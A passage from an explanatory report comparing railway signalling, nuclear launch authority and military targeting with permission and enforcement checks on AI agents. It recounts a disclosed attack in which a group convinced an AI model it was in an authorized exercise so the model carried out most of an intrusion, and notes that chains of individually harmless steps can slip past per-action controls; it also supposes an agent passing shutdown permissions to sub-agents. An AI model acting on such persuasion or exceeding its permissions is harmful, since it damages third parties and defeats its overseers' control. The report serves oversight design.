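| 22.89 | The display tells the driver to start braking |
| 23.29 | Nine seconds later, a driver who has not braked is above the permitted speed and gets a warning |
| 23.47 | Four seconds after that, the computer applies the emergency brake |
| 25.00 | The train has stopped, even on the computer's pessimistic assumptions |

The computer assumes that the true speed is about 3 per cent higher than measured, that any acceleration continues while the brakes build up, and that the rails are wet. It also uses a braking force that the train would achieve on dry rails in all but one in 100 million emergency stops. A high-speed train at 300 km/h needs 7,513 metres to stop.

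ETCS therefore acts well before the limit. An enforcement point for an AI agent must do the same if work continues after the order to stop. Suppose an agent is allowed to send 10,000 emails and sends 100 a second. If a stop order takes five seconds to reach the mail server, the enforcement point must issue it by the time the agent has sent 9,500.

If the radio block centre extends the authority to kilometre 30 before the train reaches kilometre 22.89, the driver can keep going at full speed. If the stretch from kilometre 23 to 25 has a time limit and the train is delayed past it, the authority shortens to kilometre 23.

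Withdrawing an authority early is harder. ERA's glossary defines revocation as the cancellation of a permission already given, but Darowski and colleagues read the current specification as allowing only cooperative shortening. The control centre proposes a nearer stopping point, and the onboard computer accepts it if the train can still stop there with normal braking. The control centre can also order an emergency stop, but a train travelling at 160 km/h cannot stop in time if it is 500 metres from a rockfall. The signaller cannot safely give the track to another train until the first has accepted the shorter authority or stopped. Zhu and Wang's revocation scheme for agents requires similar confirmation.

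Signalling equipment doesn't detect every danger. Europe's Rail's *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by Signaller action* (2026), a working document from an EU research partnership, covers cases in which a train driver, a track worker or a weather service warns the signaller. A companion draft, *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), aims to avoid the effect of a general radio alarm, which usually covers more than the dangerous area. Similarly, someone who suspects a supplier of fraud would want to stop a purchasing agent from buying from that supplier without halting all its purchases.

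### Counterparts in an AI agent's permission

| Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Position corrected at each balise | Progress confirmed from a record the agent cannot edit |
| Route locked by the interlocking | Money, records or equipment reserved so that no other agent can use them at the same time |
| End of authority and speed limits | Scope, including limits on how fast the agent may act |
| Time limit on a section | Expiry of part of a permission |
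| Authentication code | Signature on the permit |
| Onboard computer connected to the brakes | Enforcement point |
| "Staff responsible" mode | Override |
| Legal record of movements and messages | Authorization record |

The onboard computer is separate from the driver, whether human or software. In automatic driving mode, software controls the motors and brakes, while ETCS still supervises the train and can override the software by braking. The check does not depend on how the driver decides what to do.

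The override also differs from the one at Vanderbilt, which gave the nurse access to many more drugs. When a train has no valid authority, for example, the driver can move it in "staff responsible" mode and takes full responsibility for doing so, but the computer imposes a speed limit. An agent's override could likewise lift one restriction and tighten others, such as the spending limit.

The train operator supplies the braking performance, while the company that runs the track supplies the gradients and speed limits and decides how reliable the braking must be. Because these responsibilities are set in advance, investigators of an overrun can ask whose figure was wrong. ERA concedes that the division is less clear for trains whose make-up varies, because the driver enters one braking figure and the track company supplies corrections to it.

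The authentication is dated. Darowski and colleagues found that old radio and balise technology leaves weaknesses even on lines with optional protections. A movement authority can also be incomplete without any attack on the system.

### The Cambrian Coast line, 20 October 2017

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used ETCS without lineside signals since 2011, as a pilot for Britain's main lines. The following account is from *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). The coastal branch had seven temporary speed restrictions to give people at level crossings time to see a train coming. Signallers in Machynlleth entered the restrictions into a server called GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre to include in movement authorities.

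Shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself, as its programmers had designed it to do whenever it detected conflicting authorities. It restarted 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary restrictions because they were stored in volatile memory. GEST should have sent them again but didn't.

The design failed closed at first, since no train could get an authority until a signaller unlocked the radio block centre. Signallers first had to compare the restrictions on GEST's screen with a printed list. The screen showed all seven restrictions in place with green flags, and GEST had enabled the unlock button. Normal service resumed at about 11:19 p.m.

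The next morning, three trains ran along the coast and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02, a fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h, though nobody was hurt. Its driver then reported a fault with the cab display, and a technician found that no train was receiving the restrictions.

The movement authorities were correctly formed and came from the right source. *EuroRadio FIS* (2023), a specification from UNISIG, the industry consortium behind ETCS, defines an authentication code that detects only changes made after a message leaves the sender, so it cannot detect anything the sender left out. An authority with a missing speed restriction is identical to one for a line that has no restriction, so the onboard computer enforced the ordinary line speed.

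### Why the second check failed

GEST's software had three relevant parts. One communicated with the radio block centre, another communicated with the signallers' screen, and the part between them compared and transferred the data. RAIB concluded that the middle part had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database entry. As a result, the restrictions did not reach the radio block centre and the screen kept showing data from before the restart. The outer parts tested their connections every half second and found them working, but nothing monitored the middle part.

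Laboratory tests showed that this fault would have produced an error message on a terminal in the equipment room, where nobody normally worked. Neither the signallers' training nor their manual mentioned the message.

European rules grade safety functions from level 1 to level 4. ETCS has to meet level 4, meaning less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, but GEST met only level 2. Its designers at Ansaldo STS relied on the signallers' check of the screen to make up for this known shortfall. For that to work, the screen had to get its information by a different route from the one that carried the restrictions, but both routes depended on the same part of the program. Citigroup's trader also relied on a false figure, but the correct value was elsewhere on the trader's screen, whereas the signallers' printed list could only confirm what the restrictions should have been.

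Several reviews missed the fault:

- *Requirements.* Nobody wrote down that the two routes had to be separate. Engineers in France prepared the software requirements, and a team in Spain that probably did not know of the need built the software.
- *Testing.* The hazard analysis identified a wrong display as a danger but did not trace how one stopped component could cause it. The relevant test did not cover that case.
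- *Independent assessment.* The safety argument relied on a version of GEST for a French high-speed line that was still in development. The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, asked for evidence of a full independent assessment and accepted a review by the French railway instead. The French project later moved the restrictions to memory that survives a restart, which removed the problem there.
- *The client.* Network Rail, which owns the line, accepted the safety documents. RAIB thought it probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed requirements.

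### What RAIB recommended

RAIB made five recommendations. Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for overseeing purchases of safety-critical software, improve how the industry learns from software failures, and preserve data after a failure on the Cambrian lines. Hitachi STS, which had absorbed Ansaldo, should review its safety processes and provide a technical fix that meets level 4 without depending on signallers. The rail regulator marked the recommendations on learning from failures and the technical fix as closed in March 2024, according to Stewart's letter *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2024).

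RAIB made its recommendation on data because evidence had been lost. Staff restoring the service had no instructions on what to save, so they deleted the database and let new entries overwrite GEST's event log. RAIB needed a laboratory replica to reconstruct the failure and still could not confirm the cause. An AI agent's records need protection from the people repairing it, who may have good reasons to clear them. RAIB does not assign blame or liability, so its report explains the failure but not who should face consequences.

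Staff at Machynlleth introduced a check that did not depend on GEST's screen. At first, they re-entered the restrictions by hand after every restart and sent out a test train. Later, they verified the restrictions with a separate data logger, and maintenance staff began checking daily that trains were receiving them.

The same failure could affect the hospital agent that adjusts doses. Suppose its permission excludes 12 patients whose treatment a specialist is reviewing, but the list of exclusions fails to load. The system then issues a validly signed permit with no exclusions. To prevent this, each permit could include the list's version and number of entries, and the enforcement point could compare both with a separate copy. A permit without these details would be invalid, so "no exclusions" would have to be stated explicitly. The hospital could also keep a fictitious patient on the list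 and regularly test that the agent's requests for that patient fail.

### What a railway can specify and an agent's principal often cannot

ETCS works because a few numbers can describe a train's situation. The train moves along a surveyed track, its limits are places and speeds, and the onboard computer can calculate its stopping distance. Stopping is also usually safe, so the computer can respond sensibly to almost any uncertainty by stopping the train.

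Getting the data right is still difficult. In 2019 a French high-speed train under ETCS went through a turnout at La Milesse, on the line from Paris to Rennes, at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) reports that French investigators then recommended using formal proof tools, among others, to assess how railways validate ETCS data. Lecomte and Germain catalogued 147 rules from the ETCS specifications and found that their system could check only 43 using track data. The others required a simulation of the onboard computer, more detailed decoding of messages, or knowledge of how staff operate the railway.

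In this project, the AI model Claude drafts the rules in a mathematical language. A solver then applies them to the track data, and a person reviews each draft. The tools have already rejected a scenario from Claude that had valid syntax but broke the rules. By July 2026 the project had formalised 22 of the 43 rules and had not yet published full results, so it is better evidence of how to divide the work than of how often the method succeeds.

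Many tasks for agents cannot be reduced to rules of this kind. A purchasing agent's £500 limit resembles a speed limit, and a list of compatible products could determine which pipette tips it may buy. But if a company tells an agent to settle customers' complaints fairly, nobody can list every acceptable settlement in advance, and even afterwards reasonable people may disagree about whether a settlement was fair. The company could cap refunds and forbid certain promises, but the agent could obey every limit and still treat a customer badly.

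Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If an enforcement point halts an agent halfway through moving patients' records to a new system, doctors may find part of a patient's history in the old system and part in the new one. The permission therefore has to identify points where the agent can safely stop, and the enforcement point should let the agent start a stage only if the agent is authorized to continue to the next safe stopping point.

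Short, renewable authorities may still help when nobody can specify the whole task. The company could let the agent settle ten complaints, have a person review the results, and then authorize ten more. The reviewer would still have to judge fairness without a formula, but a bad pattern would affect ten customers instead of thousands. This method does not work when a single decision can do all the harm.

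## Nuclear weapons release: codes, two people and delegated authority

A single decision to launch a nuclear weapon is enough to cause catastrophic harm, and nobody can recall a missile in flight. In the United States, only the president may order a launch, but the president cannot physically carry it out. That requires officers who can verify the order and who must act together. Much of the procedure is secret, but enough is public to compare it with an authorization check on an AI agent.

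### From the order to the missile

For a Minuteman, the land-based missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. *Order.* The president chooses a strike plan, normally after a call with advisers, and proves their identity to a military command centre with a code from a card.
2. *Transmission.* The command centre sends a coded message to the launch crews.
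3. *Authentication.* Two officers in a launch control centre open a safe that has two locks, so that neither can open it alone. It holds a sealed authenticator, an envelope with a code inside. Both officers compare this code with the one in the message.
4. *Launch.* If they agree that the codes match, they turn their keys at the same moment. A crew in another launch control centre must do the same.

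On a submarine, the commanding officer and the executive officer must both agree that the launch order is valid. Some of the keys they need are in safes that nobody on board can open until the order arrives with the means of opening them. The crew therefore cannot launch without permission, much as an AI purchasing agent cannot place an order without the supplier's password, which the company withholds.

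A **permissive action link** (PAL) is a lock in or on the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code. With some early versions, two people each knew only part of the code. The most advanced type takes a 12-digit code and disables the weapon after several wrong attempts. A PAL is an enforcement point built into the thing it protects, so the lock stays with the weapon if someone steals it.

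Some weapons also check their physical environment before arming. A missile warhead may arm only after its sensors have registered strong acceleration, then free fall, then the forces of re-entry. Even someone with the right code would therefore find it hard to detonate the warhead in storage.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These aims conflict. If each officer has a one in 1,000 chance of turning a key without a valid order, and the same chance of failing to turn it when the order is genuine, then the **two-person rule**, which requires two officers to launch, cuts the chance of an unauthorized launch from one in 1,000 to one in a million. But it roughly doubles the chance of a failed launch, to about one in 500.

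A spare pair of officers who could launch the same missile would recover most of the lost reliability. Failures would fall to about one in 250,000, while unauthorized launches would rise only to two in a million. These figures are invented and assume that people fail independently, but some failures affect every crew at once. If an attack destroys the command centre, no crew receives an order, and if someone forges a valid order, every crew will find that the codes match. Spreading codes and authority more widely protects against the loss of the command centre but gives more people the means to forge an order.

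The US military resisted permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, for years, partly because a malfunction could disable weapons in a crisis. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for US nuclear weapons in Europe, where an ally's forces or an invading army might seize a weapon. Besides guarding against unauthorized use, the locks let the United States disperse its weapons there more widely, which made them harder to destroy. Installation was slow elsewhere. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some short-range weapons still had no PAL.

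Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, set the Minuteman code to eight zeros because it feared that codes would be unavailable in a war. He said that crews confirmed this setting as part of their launch checklists until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Both statements could be true, since nobody has fired a Minuteman in war. If Blair was right, Strategic Air Command controlled the code for a lock that was supposed to restrain it, and made that code worthless. This would be a more serious version of what happened at Citigroup, where traders raised their own limits.

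### Hering's question

In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from "a sane president". Hering was a Vietnam veteran training for a Minuteman missile crew. The Air Force took him out of training and in 1975 discharged him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". It told a board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering answered that he did, "because I am a human being". General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had attached his own conditions to obeying. Hering insisted that he had always been willing to follow orders and had only wanted to learn what checks existed on the president.

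A code that matches the sealed authenticator is evidence that the order is genuine, meaning that it came through the president's command system and nobody altered it. Hering's question remains open because a match doesn't show whether the president was sane or the strike lawful. Unlike the hospital administrator in the earlier example, the president does have the power to order the action, so Hering was questioning whether a particular use of that power was legitimate.

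US officers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and the law of war forbids, for example, attacking civilians as such. But a launch crew does not know the reasons for a strike, so it can hardly tell whether the order is lawful. The Air Force therefore had a practical point, because crews that examined the president's reasons would have almost no information to go on, and an enemy might come to doubt that the United States would retaliate.

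Someone earlier in the chain has to check that an order is lawful, and the senior officers who advise the president are better placed to do this than the launch crew. General John Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. However, nothing in the launch message proves to the crew that anyone made this check. An order could carry a second code, released only by an official who had reviewed its legality. The crew could verify that code without learning anything about the target. An AI agent's enforcement point could similarly require a signature from someone competent to make judgments that the software cannot make.

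### Should one person decide?

The two-person rule applies to the crews but not to the president. Defenders of this arrangement argue that the president would have only minutes to decide, since a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour and one from a nearby submarine sooner. If a second person had to approve the launch, that person could be dead, out of contact or undecided, and an enemy might plan its attack around that weakness. Defenders add that an elected civilian should hold this power rather than a general, and that responsibility is clear when one person decides. That clarity is worth less than usual in a nuclear war, which might destroy the institutions that would judge the president.

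Critics reply that a single person can be ill, drunk or misinformed, and that the argument that there is too little time applies only when an attack is already under way. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first usually has more time to decide. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed forbidding a first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would leave the decision to the president but require the defence secretary to certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general to certify that it is lawful.

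China reportedly requires both the Communist Party's Politburo and its Central Military Commission to agree before it puts nuclear weapons on alert or uses them. Xi Jinping heads both bodies, so they may not be very independent of each other. A certificate from US cabinet members would have a similar weakness, because the president can dismiss them. The president would still have to persuade someone, and the certificate would leave a record.

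The critics have the better case on first use, where there is less reason for haste. Retaliation is harder to judge, partly because the president may not know whether an attack is real. In 1979 and 1980, US warning systems falsely indicated Soviet attacks. A second approver might catch such an error, but might also delay the decision until a response was no longer possible.

### Authority given in advance

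For decades the president's authority was less exclusive than the public believed. A 1948 policy reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president. A 1956 policy allowed advance authorization, and in 1957 President Eisenhower issued secret instructions that let some commanders use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if they could not reach him.

Delegation was mainly meant to deter a "decapitating" attack, one that kills the president before he can order a response. An enemy would gain little from such an attack if commanders could still retaliate. The line of succession was a poor substitute because many successors would also be in Washington. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, said in 1981 that most of them were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command.

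Commanders were often unable to reach the president. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, the Pacific command in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. Its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, passed the authority on to subordinates, some of whom regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

The scope of delegated authority could also be far too broad. Until October 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or missing. The plan applied even if the initial attack was conventional, and regardless of which country was responsible. President Johnson then approved a limited response against "the appropriate country" instead.

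The government did not officially disclose Eisenhower's delegation until 1998. When a House subcommittee asked about it in 1976, Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral appearing as an expert witness, described a later delegation to the air defence command but expressed "serious doubt" that Eisenhower had made one.

Congress could not hold presidents to account for a delegation it did not know existed. Secrecy about the codes and the exact conditions is easy to defend, but hiding the delegation itself is harder to justify. Ellsberg pointed out that hiding it also defeated its purpose, since an enemy who did not know about the delegation would not be deterred by it. A closed congressional committee could have reviewed the terms without publishing them.

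Blair said that President Clinton quietly rolled back the practice around 1993 but left codes in military custody. If so, commanders still had some of the means to act after losing permission to do so. Zhu and Wang's scheme for revoking an agent's authority is meant to close this kind of gap. A State Department advisory board wrote in 2016 that there was no delegation in advance, but that arrangements for when leaders cannot be reached "might be an exception". Eisenhower wrote his instructions for that case. The public does not know how much authority, if any, commanders hold today.

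Standing permissions for software can have the same faults. Suppose a company lets an AI agent shut down servers if it detects an intrusion and no manager responds. The second condition is met every night while the managers sleep, the agent may pass the permission to sub-agents, and "servers" may include machines the intruder has not touched. A safer permission would name the servers, forbid further delegation and expire after a set time. It would also require evidence of both the intrusion and the failed contact from sources the agent does not control. The people who would have to judge a shutdown afterwards should know beforehand that the permission exists.

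Unlike fixed software, a commander with advance authority can recognise that a silent radio probably means bad weather rather than an attack. The Soviet Union automated part of this judgment in Dead Hand, a system it built to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Public accounts differ on how much the officers who operate the system decide.

### Promises to keep humans in control

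U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. The section contains no explicit ban, penalty or inspection, and it also supports the use of AI in early warning networks and planning.

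A Senate committee went further in June 2026 with a draft of the next defence act that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would still let AI help select nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, and the committee's ban can become law through the defence act only if the final version includes it.

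Other commitments are policies that a later government can change. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because the promise includes "informing" decisions, it also covers AI that interprets a warning, which a ban on AI launch decisions might not. In a June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, President Trump told the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and preserving the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

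In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it as an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved. His account did not mention nuclear weapons specifically, and neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

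The leaders of the United States, China and Russia also issued a joint declaration that month. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, reported that it promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but contained no arms-control commitments, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with it. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly found in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that the governments of nuclear-armed states readily disavow AI that launches weapons on its own but have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

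None of these promises includes a way to verify it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state is unlikely to show a rival the software in its command centres, and it could change the software after the inspectors left. The United States and Russia no longer have a legal basis even for the older kind of inspection, because New START, their last treaty limiting strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Perry World House is more hopeful about AI because much of the technology is commercial in origin, so its testing standards are already partly public and an agreement could refer to them. States could then compare how they test AI, but could not confirm what they have installed. The United States and China agreed in September to create a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It might help one side ask about a suspicious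 event, but that side would have to rely on the other's answer.

A state could also keep its promise while leaving the human little to decide. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. If an AI system had merged every source into one confident assessment, an officer like him might have had nothing to test it against. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn human launch authority from a broad principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard would be to give decision-makers at least one warning source that no AI has processed. Another would be to keep codes and launch keys in human hands. A state could show visitors the keys without revealing the codes, but the visitors would still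 have to trust that the missile could not be launched some other way.

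## Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

Only the president may order a US nuclear strike, but officers of many ranks can authorize conventional ones. Each officer may approve only certain targets and only up to a certain level of expected harm to civilians, so the officer's authority has a scope, like the authority delegated to an AI agent. AI is used both in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and in targeting software, which recommends targets for people to approve.

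### How a commander authorizes a strike

Suppose a US commander wants to destroy an ammunition store at the edge of a town. For a strike planned in advance, the steps are roughly these:

1. *Rules of engagement.* Orders from senior command state what the force may attack, where and with which weapons. They may be stricter than the law.
2. *Target identification.* Analysts use images and other intelligence to establish that the building is an ammunition store. They also check it against a list of schools, hospitals and other sites that the force must not strike.
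3. *Collateral damage estimate.* Staff work out which civilian buildings the explosion could reach and whether a smaller weapon, another angle or another time of day would spare them. They then estimate how many civilians might still die.
4. *Legal advice.* A military lawyer advises on whether the strike is lawful, but the commander decides.
5. *Approval.* The greater the expected harm, the more senior the officer who must approve. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the defence secretary's approval. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

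The collateral damage estimate assumes the identification is correct, so a mistake in identification, the second step, can weaken all the later ones. If the target file describes a school as a barracks, the estimate counts people in nearby houses but not the pupils inside. The expected harm then looks small, and a more junior officer may be able to approve the strike.

Commanders have duties under the law of war whatever procedure their force uses. Blycha and colleagues trace these duties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, although it accepts the basic duties as binding. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must take precautions to spare civilians, and may not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target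 is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must also prevent and punish violations by their subordinates.

Tribunals judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander misled by a false target file may therefore have committed no crime, unless the circumstances called for a further check.

### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

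The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator intervention. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

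The main control is a review by three senior officials before formal development and again before the military uses the weapon. At the second review, they must verify, among other things, that the weapon has passed a legal review and realistic tests, and that operators can understand it and switch it off. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

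Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles.

This review resembles the approval of a trading algorithm before deployment, since it covers a design and leaves individual attacks to commanders. But the directive also applies during an attack, which the weapon must complete within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request operator input before continuing.

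Targeting software is mostly exempt from the review. The directive applies only to weapons, and a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds and ranks the targets, as long as an operator selects them. A program could recommend a thousand targets a day without approval from the three officials.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. In November, Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had issued one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for updated definitions.

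The Senate committee that proposed banning AI from nuclear launch decisions also proposed writing the human judgment requirement into law. The committee's draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, according to Arms Control Today. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

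### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Its members have agreed on a non-binding guiding principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Decisions there require consensus, so a single state can block them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*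 (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will continue drafting it until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). Any member can still block a binding text at a later meeting. For now, autonomous weapons remain subject to the general law of war and each state's own policies.

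### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

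US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting software. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Erfan relates that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that several failures contributed. The intelligence was flawed, the satellite images were out of date, and the military relied too much on AI for work that had once taken human analysts hours. Staffing cuts had also weakened the Pentagon's work on protecting civilians, which it had expanded in a department-wide policy in December 2023 (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*). Press reports citing US officials also said the military ignored warnings,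 according to Newsweek.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in that strike. Petraeus was giving an opinion and Amodei was describing how the system is supposed to work, so neither statement establishes what happened.

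The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also cites a CNN report that the military delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. There is therefore no official public account of who approved the target, when, and what they saw. The leaks may be accurate, but officials choose what to leak, and some may prefer to blame software or budget cuts rather than officers.

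### Is human approval enough?

If Petraeus is right, an officer approved the strike, but whether that approval was a real check depends on what the officer could see. If the satellite image in the file was older than the school, even a careful officer would have seen only the site's earlier use. A recent image might have shown the school.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had shared the approvals without a break, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. However, militaries prepare many targets before a war begins, so officers may have approved the school site days or weeks earlier. Earlier approval would have left more time for checking, but also more time for the evidence to go out of date before launch.

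An approval identifies one person who took part, but accountability in Bovens's sense requires more. If a forum questioned the officer, they might answer that the file described a military site and that Maven had recommended it. The forum would then have to question whoever maintained the file, received the warnings, cut the staff and decided how far to rely on Maven. If it blamed "the AI" instead, nobody would have to answer for what happened, and if it stopped at the officer, it might just be blaming the nearest human, as happened to some extent at Vanderbilt.

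The available forums are also weak. The Pentagon is investigating itself, and if it disciplined people in private, the victims' families could not tell. Congress can question officials but was still asking for the findings in July. The UN mission published its judgment but cannot punish US officers.

Human approval alone is therefore not enough. An inquiry would also need a record showing how old the images were, who last verified the target, what Maven displayed, how long the approver had to decide, and any warnings and who received them. The Senate draft's requirement to record targeting data and logic would provide part of that record.

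An enforcement point could also prevent some of these errors without recognising a school. It could treat each target identification as a permission that expires, and refuse to release a weapon unless someone had checked the site against a recent image. Staff under pressure might renew identifications without checking, much as people dismiss warnings they see too often. The system could make this harder by requiring the new image and the name of the analyst who examined it.

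### Oktenli's case for a mechanism

The missing piece in US policy, according to Burak Oktenli in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, is a mechanism. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, but nothing in an autonomous system guarantees that anyone exercises it before the system acts. Oktenli identifies three gaps:

- *Slow review.* If a system acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can intervene, the commander is responsible for a decision that no human made.
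- *Harmless steps.* Moving, scanning and opening a connection may each be permissible, but together they can amount to an attack. A control that examines each step separately will miss this.
- *Persuasion.* An enemy who controls what a model reads may talk it out of its own restrictions. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of an intrusion against roughly 30 organisations.

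The article proposes three design properties in response. First, a mechanism outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware that the model does not control, should enforce permission at the point of action. Second, before a high-stakes action, the system should wait a limited time for authorization and abort if none arrives. Third, the system's autonomy should depend on what the action affects. It could collect sensor data or change position on its own, but a person would have to approve a strike that risked irreversible harm. The operator would see four possible outcomes: act, hand over to a human, hold or abort.

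An outside check protects well against persuasion, for the same reasons it does with a purchasing agent, and aborting when authorization is missing addresses slow review. The third property does less to stop a series of individually harmless steps than Oktenli suggests, because a rule about what each action affects still examines actions one at a time, so a series of low-stakes steps could pass. The mechanism would also need to track the sequence, as a cumulative cap does for spending.

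Oktenli slightly overstates the lack of a mechanism, because Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to stop or ask for operator input when they cannot meet the commander's limits on time and area. But the directive does not require that enforcement come from outside the weapon's own AI.

Minab is a harder case for the proposal, which is meant mainly to stop a machine from acting before a human has decided. If an officer approved the strike, an outside mechanism would have found a valid authorization. It might also have treated the school as a low-risk target because the file listed it as military. Oktenli would return control to a human when trust in the system's inputs falls, but this works only if something detects that the inputs have become unreliable.

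### A named officer and a machine-readable plan

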